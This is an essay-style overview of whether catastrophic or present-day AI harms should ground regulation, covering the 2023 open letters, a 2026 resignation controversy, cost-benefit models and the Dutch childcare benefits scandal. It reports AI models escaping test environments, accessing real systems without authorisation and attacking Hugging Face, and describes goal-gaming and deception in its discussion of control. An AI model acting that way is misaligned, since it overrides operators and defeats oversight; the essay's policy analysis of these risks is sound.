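# Catastrophic and ordinary AI risks as grounds for regulation

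## The two kinds of risk and how they came to compete

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) give two main reasons. One is the damage that AI systems already do, for example when an employer's software rejects job applicants because of their sex. The other is that more capable systems might one day kill a great many people, or everyone. A government can in principle act on both, but advocates of each have argued for years over attention, money and the content of laws. A third group rejects both as grounds for new laws. The argument mostly involved researchers and campaigners until September 2026, when it reached the White House.

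### Terms

Ordinary harm means damage from AI that is already occurring or is of a familiar kind, such as discrimination, fraud, misinformation or job loss. The hiring software is an example. The field that studies these harms is usually called AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the words that distinguish AI ethics papers from AI safety papers. It found that the ethics papers deal mainly with the social effects of systems in use, such as algorithmic bias, fairness and software that manages people at work. The safety papers were more likely to discuss how to read a model's internal workings or monitor its written reasoning.

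Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes mass deaths or very large damage. For example, someone could cause one by following an AI model's instructions to make and release a deadly virus. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, set the threshold at the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

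Existential risk, the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An example would be AI systems that run armies and power grids, stop obeying people, and prove impossible to switch off. This would also be a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct them. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a survey that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The catastrophes in the state laws start at harm to fifty people, about one in 160 million of those now alive, which is far below the scale that campaigners against extinction have in mind.

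Some harms can be classed as ordinary or catastrophic depending on their scale. Suppose criminals use an AI model to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and it closes one hospital for a week. Ambulances go elsewhere, surgeons postpone operations, and two patients die. This is an ordinary harm, extortion with a new tool. Now suppose the same program spreads through a shared software supplier to forty hospitals. If deaths pass 50 or losses pass $1 billion, the event crosses the numerical threshold for a catastrophe, although the criminals, the model and the software flaw are the same. Even afterwards, the classification may be uncertain because deaths from delayed treatment are hard to count. If an AI system had launched the attack without anyone asking it to, the event would also be a loss of control, whether it closed one hospital or forty.

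Much of the confusion in the debate comes from assuming that ordinary harm is present, small and documented, while catastrophe is future, large and forecast. These properties don't always occur together. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) separated the labels "near-term" and "long-term" into four dimensions: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon their effects arrive, how certain the effects are and how extreme they are. Two of these concern time, which leaves three separate contrasts, each a matter of degree.

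A risk's size, its timing and the strength of the evidence for it can vary independently. Mass unemployment is a familiar kind of harm, but on the scale people fear it is still a forecast. Biased screening of job applicants does limited harm to each person, but if thousands of employers buy the same program, the total harm can be very large without any single event that would meet a threshold of 50 deaths. A virus made with a model already on sale would need no future technology. The argument that present harms are real and extinction is speculation is therefore about timing and evidence, while the reply that extinction would be worse than anything else is only about size.

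### What the ground of a regulation decides

The ground of a regulation is the harm that lawmakers want it to prevent. The choice of ground determines whom the regulation covers, what it requires and when it applies.

A legislature that acts because of biased hiring will write rules for employers and vendors of hiring software, however small the model the software uses. It will probably require them to test for unequal rejection rates, tell applicants that software assessed them, and offer an appeal. These duties start when an employer uses the software on a person, and if they fail to prevent harm, a court can award compensation. A legislature that acts because of possible catastrophe will regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build it. It will require tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft of the model,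 and incident reports. These duties have to start before release, perhaps during training, because compensation is of little use after a catastrophe and of no use after human extinction. The hiring law might therefore not apply to a company that trained a dangerous model but never sold it, and the frontier law would not apply to a small vendor of discriminatory software.

Some measures, such as outside audits and liability for damage, can address either kind of risk. Both of these appeared in the letter that brought the dispute to wide public attention.

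### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. Later that month *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large technological risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

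The signatories based this request on more than the risk of extinction. They asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and whether companies should automate away all jobs, before turning to nonhuman minds that might replace people and to the loss of control of civilisation. Their remedies were just as mixed. They called for tracking large pools of computing power and funding safety research, but also for watermarks to identify synthetic media, audits, and liability for harm. They also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by leading figures in AI ethics on the harms of large language models.

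On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms already occurring. They listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed the letter's emphasis to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future and which they called a dangerous ideology. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose training data and model designs, hold companies accountable for their products' outputs, and prevent exploitative labour practices.

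The word "none" was too strong, since the signatories of the pause letter had raised propaganda and job loss, and Gebru and colleagues endorsed the proposal for watermarks. But the letter did not mention the workers who develop trauma from filtering a model's outputs, or the artists whose work companies took without payment. The two sides also disagreed about who acts. The letter described AI systems as "powerful digital minds" that might escape their creators. Gebru and colleagues objected that such language shifts responsibility away from the companies, and wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

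On 30 May 2023 a second text left out the ordinary harms. Its single sentence of 22 words placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement's brevity let people with very different politics agree, but it also meant that readers could not tell which government policies, if any, the signatories wanted.

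Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* included two objections to the statement that later critics would repeat. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said that talk of hypothetical risks distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". Baker also called the statement self-serving hype, and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it a form of bluffing by companies that wanted to consolidate their hold on the industry. The objections are independent, since a warning's sincerity does not determine whether it distracts people. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered the first objection by saying that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

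By the following March the competition had moved from newspapers to government. Data & Society (2024), a research institute, publicised a letter in which civil-society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, called for the new US AI Safety Institute to keep a broad view of "AI safety" that covered every kind of algorithmic harm, and not to let newer concerns overshadow well-known ones. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) later called the underlying claim the Distraction Argument: because talent, funding and attention are finite, devoting them to unlikely disasters takes them away from people whom AI is already hurting. Whether this happens is an empirical question. The paper also found an objection from the other side, where some researchers doubt that the recommendations of AI ethics are tractable.

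### September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models under test had broken out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The damage was small and documented, but many people in the industry took it as evidence of large risks still to come. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a statement on "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make slowing possible. Fortune (2026) noted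 that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives"; superintelligence is AI that exceeds human intelligence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it well but were racing anyway because they believed no competitor would behave as responsibly.

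Coxon also claimed that the people building AI, his colleagues among them, earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives soften this in public. Two Anthropic employees then supported him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is a longer period than Coxon's, since the end of the decade was then little more than four years away. Hubinger added, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher there, wrote that the more senior the employee, the greater the concern.

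These statements are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but much weaker evidence of what will happen. Axios urged readers to take the warnings seriously, but in the same article called them "impossible to validate or appraise". In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, a sceptical reply posted two days after the resignation, Karpf (2026) accepted that the researchers were sincere but denied that this was a reason for anyone else to believe them. He pointed out that nearly all of the AI safety community belongs to one intellectual movement, the Rationalists, so agreement among its members is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

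Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public opinion, which had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and partly to the fact that a belief can spread because people keep meeting it, whether or not it is true. If that is right, the size of the audience is not evidence for or against Coxon's claims. It did affect politicians, however. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development.

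On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The backlash was just as quick. President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax on 14 September, the same day that the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for urgent action on "unprecedented risks", RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported. The president's AI adviser David Sacks had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest wave was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*,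 collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on AI safety advocates. All nine predated September and spiked right after the resignation. Johnston runs a group that campaigns for oversight of AI companies, and he chose the accounts because they were spreading these attacks. The timing fits an organised campaign, but it also fits many people being annoyed by the same post.

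Some replies came from the opposite political direction. According to Alexander, who rejects all three claims, commentators said the companies wanted to advertise their products as powerful, to draw attention away from nearer harms, or to obtain rules that only large firms could satisfy. Some had thus gone beyond the 2023 complaint about distraction and accused the companies of intending it.

By the autumn of 2026, there were four competing positions. Supporters of the first want governments to regulate frontier AI because it might cause a catastrophe, and to do so before anyone can prove that one is coming. Supporters of the second would put present harms first and judge AI law by what it does for the people AI systems already injure. Supporters of the third oppose new regulation on either ground. Supporters of the fourth want governments to regulate both kinds of risk, because they think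 the two compete less than their advocates suppose. Critics of the catastrophe case, meaning people who deny that it should be the main ground for regulation, therefore include some who want much more law and some who want no new law.

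## The case for regulating AI because of possible catastrophe

People who want governments to regulate frontier AI because of a possible catastrophe don't need to show that one is likely. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI capabilities are growing fast.
2. Developers cannot yet reliably control the systems they build.
3. Some of the failures that could follow are irreversible.
4. Competition stops any one company from slowing down by itself.
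5. The state therefore has to act, and has to do so before the harm occurs.

Amodei and Bengio have each set out most of these steps at length. Amodei, whose company would have to follow the rules, published essays on the subject in June, September and November 2026. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answered objections one at a time in 2024, when GPT-4 was still a leading model. They reach similar conclusions but disagree about how much anyone knows about making AI safe.

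### From fast progress to government action

In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now do a growing share of building their successors, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter signed by AI company employees, raises the same worry. It says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, so direct competitors agree on the point. But the signers all work inside the industry, and outsiders cannot check much of what they see there.

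Bengio explains that automated research could matter a great deal because a company that trained one model with the skills of a top AI researcher could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, multiplying its research staff almost immediately. It is uncertain how much this would speed up progress, since the copies would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. The argument depends only on AI changing faster than governments can respond, a claim that is easier to defend. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, if not decades. Congress can take several years to pass a single law, and Amodei notes in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the major AI companies' code.

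Bengio wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system smarter than people behaves morally, or even as its developers intend. Part of the difficulty is that engineers cannot write down everything they want a system to avoid, so they give it a goal and an approximate description of what is unacceptable. If the goal is hard to reach within those limits, the system is likely to find a solution that fits the wording but defeats the purpose. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list without refusing anyone treatment. The system could shorten the list by moving half the patients to a second one marked "under review", without refusing anyone. Corporate lawyers find similar gaps in statutes, and legislatures close them afterwards. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to close such gaps with a system more capable than the best legal team.

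Amodei is more hopeful in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's precautions are far too weak, complained in a mostly sympathetic commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The disagreement affects what a law should do. If careful work makes AI safe, the law has to make every company work carefully, but if nobody yet knows how to do that work, the law has to hold development back until somebody does. Either way, current methods fall short, and Amodei's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out without being asked.

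The argument for acting in advance is much stronger for catastrophes that people can't reverse. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would far exceed the thresholds in the state laws, but people could repair the machines. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading. A developer also can't recall a published model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if someone later discovers a dangerous flaw, because anyone who has downloaded them keeps them. Extinction and a permanent loss of control are the extreme cases of irreversible harm. But even a recoverable catastrophe could leave victims with losses larger than the responsible company can pay.

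*Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anthropic has also said that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in front but achieve little else, according to Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay. Bengio compares the situation to that of fossil fuel companies, which profit from a product while everyone bears the damage to the climate.

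This claim is too strong if it means that a company cannot slow down at all. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. The company also waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on better ones. A company can evidently slow down for weeks, but Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. A company that took this much time alone would probably lose its place to a less careful rival, in which case its restraint would protect nobody. Amodei said in November that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

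The state can bind every company at once, which is the reason for turning to it if companies can't restrain themselves. But this also assumes that governments can write rules that reduce the danger, and whether they can depends on what the rules are.

### What they want governments to do

In the June essay, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that presented an unacceptable risk. Amodei treated job loss as a separate problem and suggested better statistics, wage insurance and, if the losses are large and lasting, income support.

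The employees' request in July was smaller. They asked for help in developing "the technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible. Bengio had earlier described one possible tool, advanced chips that would run only code approved by a jointly chosen authority. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By September more than 1,300 people had signed, according to Fortune. The request shows that many insiders think a slowdown may become necessary, but not that they would support any particular law.

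Amodei went further in September and said that companies must slow down. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
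- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic's outside evaluators can publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei likened the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. Nolan also reports that the global agreements would start with measures in every country's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

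The November essay partly answers this objection by turning the promises into an outline for legislation. Amodei names five principles, which Stanton describes in more detail. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, perhaps by requiring a waiting period before a much stronger new model may work on its successors. Finally, the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

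The biggest change since June is that the government could block a model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its deployment, which the June proposal already covered. This follows from the argument about recursive self-improvement, since a model that helps build its successor can be dangerous before any customer uses it. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks AI can be both safe and very useful. He would let states go further than the federal law in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

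### When a rule is worth its cost

A government that accepts the argument still has to decide how much to give up for a smaller risk. The usual method is to compare expected values, which are losses multiplied by their probabilities. A rule is worth having if

*cut in probability × loss > cost of the rule.*

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that an AI system causes one million deaths. That comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they design safety policies, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year. A rule that cuts the risk by a fifth is therefore worth $2 billion a year, and lawmakers should adopt it if it costs less than that. The table shows how these figures change if the probability is a hundred times higher or lower.

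| Yearly chance of one million deaths | Expected deaths per year | Expected loss per year | Value of cutting the risk by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $200 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.001% | 10 | $100 million | $20 million |

A rule that costs $500 million a year is worth its cost in the first two rows but not in the third. It breaks even at a yearly probability of 0.025%, or one in 4,000. Two people could agree about the value of life, the size of the disaster and the rule's effectiveness, and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the chance is one in 1,000 and the other one in 100,000.

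The estimated value of the rule depends as much on the assumption that it cuts the risk by a fifth as on the assumed probability of catastrophe. If it cuts the risk by only a fiftieth, its value falls by a factor of ten, just as it would if catastrophe were ten times less likely. Arguments about AI risk usually focus on that probability, but there is no record of averted AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much a testing requirement or a waiting period would reduce the risk.

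### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to human extinction. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks what share of national income people should spend on making it safer.

In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If everyone survives, the person enjoys the rest of a normal life. The person chooses safety spending *x* to maximise

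*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming *c*, the income left after safety spending. *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction, which falls as *x* rises. *V* is the value of the life that follows survival, and *β* reduces that value because it lies in the future. At the best choice, an extra dollar of safety does as much good as an extra dollar of consumption. This condition can be written as

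*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*,

where *s* is the share of income to spend on safety, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If *η* is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of national income.

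That is a deliberately low estimate. The full baseline assumes that the risk is 1% over the decade if nobody spends anything, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's income would remove half of that removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best choice is to spend 8.3% of GDP every year.

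The high value placed on life explains why it could be worth spending almost a sixth of the economy to cut the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he acknowledges that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

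Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With the other assumptions at their baseline, the best level of spending is zero if the risk over the decade is 0.1%.

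At the baseline risk, the first dollar of safety spending buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. At a tenth of that risk, it buys only about 30 cents' worth, so Jones recommends spending nothing. But a measure that achieved ten times as much per dollar would still be worth its cost. If companies could greatly reduce a danger by making a cheap change, such as properly securing a model's weights, a law requiring it could be justified even at the lower risk.

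The paper gives better support to large budgets for safety research than to a slowdown. Income in the model doesn't depend on how fast companies develop AI, so the model leaves out the economic growth that people would lose if development slowed. Jones also has no data on how much safety spending lowers the chance of extinction. He considers a wide range of values, but the average of 8.1% depends on the range he chose. The robust finding is that someone who cares only about people now alive should want far more than a token effort if they think the risk is around 1% and can be reduced. Jones adds that the laboratories' decisions impose large costs on others, so the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He leaves open whether the remedy should be regulation or, for example, a tax on AI chips that funds safety research.

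### Very small probabilities of very large losses

The expected-value rule can give strange advice when the possible loss is enormous. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to eight expected deaths. Some philosophers also count the people who would otherwise live in the future. If there would be 10 trillion of them, the same chance amounts to more than 10,000 expected deaths. Under the rule, a government should remove that risk before saving 9,000 people who would otherwise certainly die. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could use the rule to decide how the whole budget is spent, however weak the evidence. Critics compare the catastrophe case to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite.

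Bengio replies that the comparison to Pascal's wager fails because the probabilities are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction-level harm, and Bengio says that "probabilities of 5% are not Pascal's wager territory". He also says that many possible disasters on the way to more powerful AI would be unacceptable even though their losses would be finite.

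This is a good reply if the 5% figure deserves some trust, which is disputed. Jones's calculation shows that the case for action doesn't depend on counting future generations, and that when they are left out, a small enough risk justifies spending nothing. The argument therefore doesn't rely on infinite stakes, which would justify spending on any risk, however small.

Elsewhere in the same article, Bengio goes further, writing that extinction deserves attention even if its probability is low, and that people should make sure its probability is infinitesimal. The first claim is reasonable, because investigating a remote danger usually takes few resources. The second is much harder to defend, because reducing a probability from very small to infinitesimal could take almost any amount of resources. The rule also gives no clear direction at such low probabilities, since it is just as easy to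 imagine a remote chance that regulation causes the catastrophe, for example by letting a dictatorship build the decisive technology first and keep power forever.

### Risks that regulation creates

A more immediate danger of regulating, and the most familiar one, is that American companies would slow down and Chinese ones would not. Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. According to Stanton, he also wants to block China's remote access to data centres, protect model weights, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*,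 the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain".

That last claim is plausible for testing and reporting, which take up a small part of a company's time and money, but much less plausible for a slowdown of one or two years. If the American lead is shorter than that, the slowdown would erase it unless the export controls hold China back or China also slows down. Bengio, who calls the choice a tragic dilemma, argues that both governments have a reason to cooperate because an AI system out of control could do harm in any country. But he also fears that officials will give more weight to a rival's supremacy, a danger they know from centuries of war, than to a loss of control, which many of them regard as speculative.

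Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In the worked example, a rule that cuts a 0.1% yearly risk by a fifth prevents 200 expected deaths a year. If it also held back treatments that would have saved 300 people a year, it would do more harm than good. In an earlier paper on the trade-off between growth and extinction, Jones similarly found that people can be right to accept fairly large existential risks if AI lowers mortality. Bengio answers that finding a cure for cancer a little later is better than a gamble that might kill everyone. His argument is persuasive when the risk is several per cent and the delay is short, but not when the risk is one in 100,000. The calculation then has to include the patients who would die because treatments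 were delayed.

Regulation also gives officials power they could abuse. A government able to block AI models could favour companies that support it and punish those that don't. Amodei would confine the blocking power to the four dangers in his June proposal and add protections against political favouritism. The objection is a serious one, but governments can already do some of this without a new law. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency, and Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. A statute with defined grounds and procedures might limit this discretion if courts enforced it.

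Another concern is that regulation would burden small companies. Some bills apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. Some people have also asked Bengio to stop discussing catastrophe because they think it distracts from ordinary harms. He replied that nobody tells campaigners to stop talking about climate change for the sake of ending child labour. He thinks those worried about catastrophe and those worried about ordinary harms should be allies, since both want public oversight of AI.

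### Acting early or waiting

The main reason to regulate early is that the harm may be irreversible, but a government can also have reason to wait if it cannot recover the cost of regulating. Suppose a rule costs $3 billion to set up, which the government cannot get back. There is an even chance that the danger is real, and if it is, the rule prevents $10 billion of damage. Acting now is worth $2 billion on average (half of $10 billion, minus $3 billion). Now suppose that a year of research would settle whether the danger is real. A government that waits pays the $3 billion only if the danger is real, so its average gain rises to $3.5 billion, provided none of the damage happens during that year. Acting now is better only if more than $3 billion of the $10 billion in damage would happen during the year of waiting.

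People can also wait to use a technology instead of waiting to regulate it. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are irreversible. Whether irreversibility is a reason to delay regulation or to delay AI therefore depends on which mistake would be harder to correct. The release of a virus, which nobody could recall, would be harder to correct than a bad testing rule, which a legislature could repeal with difficulty. The comparison would be less clear if the rule let a hostile state take a permanent lead.

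Amodei used to favour waiting before passing detailed laws. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so such laws would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead came to support transparency laws, which require companies to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could use the evidence to write better rules later. Amodei makes a similar argument about the pause that the Future of Life Institute's signatories wanted in 2023. He says it was unclear how anyone would use the extra time. In his view, studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but researchers can learn from current models because they can act on their own and sometimes deceive.

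This reasonably explains why the same person can oppose a rule one year and demand it three years later. But if laws take years to pass, a government that starts writing them only when the danger is clear will have them well after it needs them. Bengio made this point in 2024 and suggested laws that set broad principles and let the regulator adapt the details, as US aviation law does. Such a law would have been less likely to lock in a mistaken test, and the regulator would have had two years to hire people and learn. In June 2026, Amodei judged that the measures governments were beginning to take were already at least a year behind the technology.

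## The case for putting present harms first

Governments are also late in dealing with harms that nobody has to forecast. People who would put present harms first want regulation to rest on damage that AI systems have already done. This is a claim about priority, and many of them accept that worse could come. They make four main arguments, any of which could fail without affecting the others:

- Investigators can identify the victims of present harms, and lawmakers already know remedies.
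- Forecasts of remote events are too uncertain to tell lawmakers what to require.
- Stories about autonomous machines hide the people and companies responsible.
- The people whom AI harms now have the least political power.

An affair in the Netherlands bears on all four, and investigators have documented it unusually well.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so some parents have to return money. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a program called the risk classification model to find applications that were likely to be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked.

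The model gave each application a risk score. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it received higher scores. The model also adjusted itself as it processed more cases, without programmers specifying the changes. When it selected a parent, the authorities suspended the payments and a civil servant reviewed the file without being able to see what had produced the score. The authorities could demand back everything they had paid over an error as small as a missing signature, and the total could easily be tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

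Other policies made this worse. The tax authorities had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to make accusations whether or not they were correct. If a parent accused of fraud owed more than €3,000, officials assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them repay in instalments. Poorer families often had more to repay because they had received larger benefits, and some families lost their homes.

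The affair became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch government in 2021. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). The average award was about €40,400. The recovery operation had by then cost about €6.9 billion of a total budget of €11.3 billion, the state secretary for finance told parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026).

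The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The state secretary, Sandra Palmen, rejected this in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), because the records show only that the authorities sent a standard letter, not how the parent responded. Palmen also refused to reassess the cases, so the dispute will probably not be settled. If exactly 20,000 awards were mistaken, there would still be almost 24,000 victims.

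It is harder to say how much of the harm the software caused. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair. Palmen lists five signs of official bias that can entitle a parent to compensation, such as stopping benefits without examining the individual case, and selection by the model is not among them. The 43,753 are therefore victims of the whole affair. A parliamentary inquiry also looked well beyond the software. It found that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice", and that the same thing could happen again, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

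A law triggered only by mass-casualty events would have missed all this, because no single event killed or injured fifty people. The awards add up to nearly €1.8 billion, well over the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, but the losses fell on tens of thousands of households over many years, and nobody could add them up until officials had assessed the claims. A frontier law would also have regulated the wrong organisation, because a tax office did the damage, using a scoring program far less capable than any frontier model.

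A rule based on known harms could have stopped the model before anyone used it. The tax authorities never assessed its effects on human rights. An independent assessor with access to the list of inputs would have seen that it included citizenship, and could have objected without a forecast.

### Known victims and known remedies

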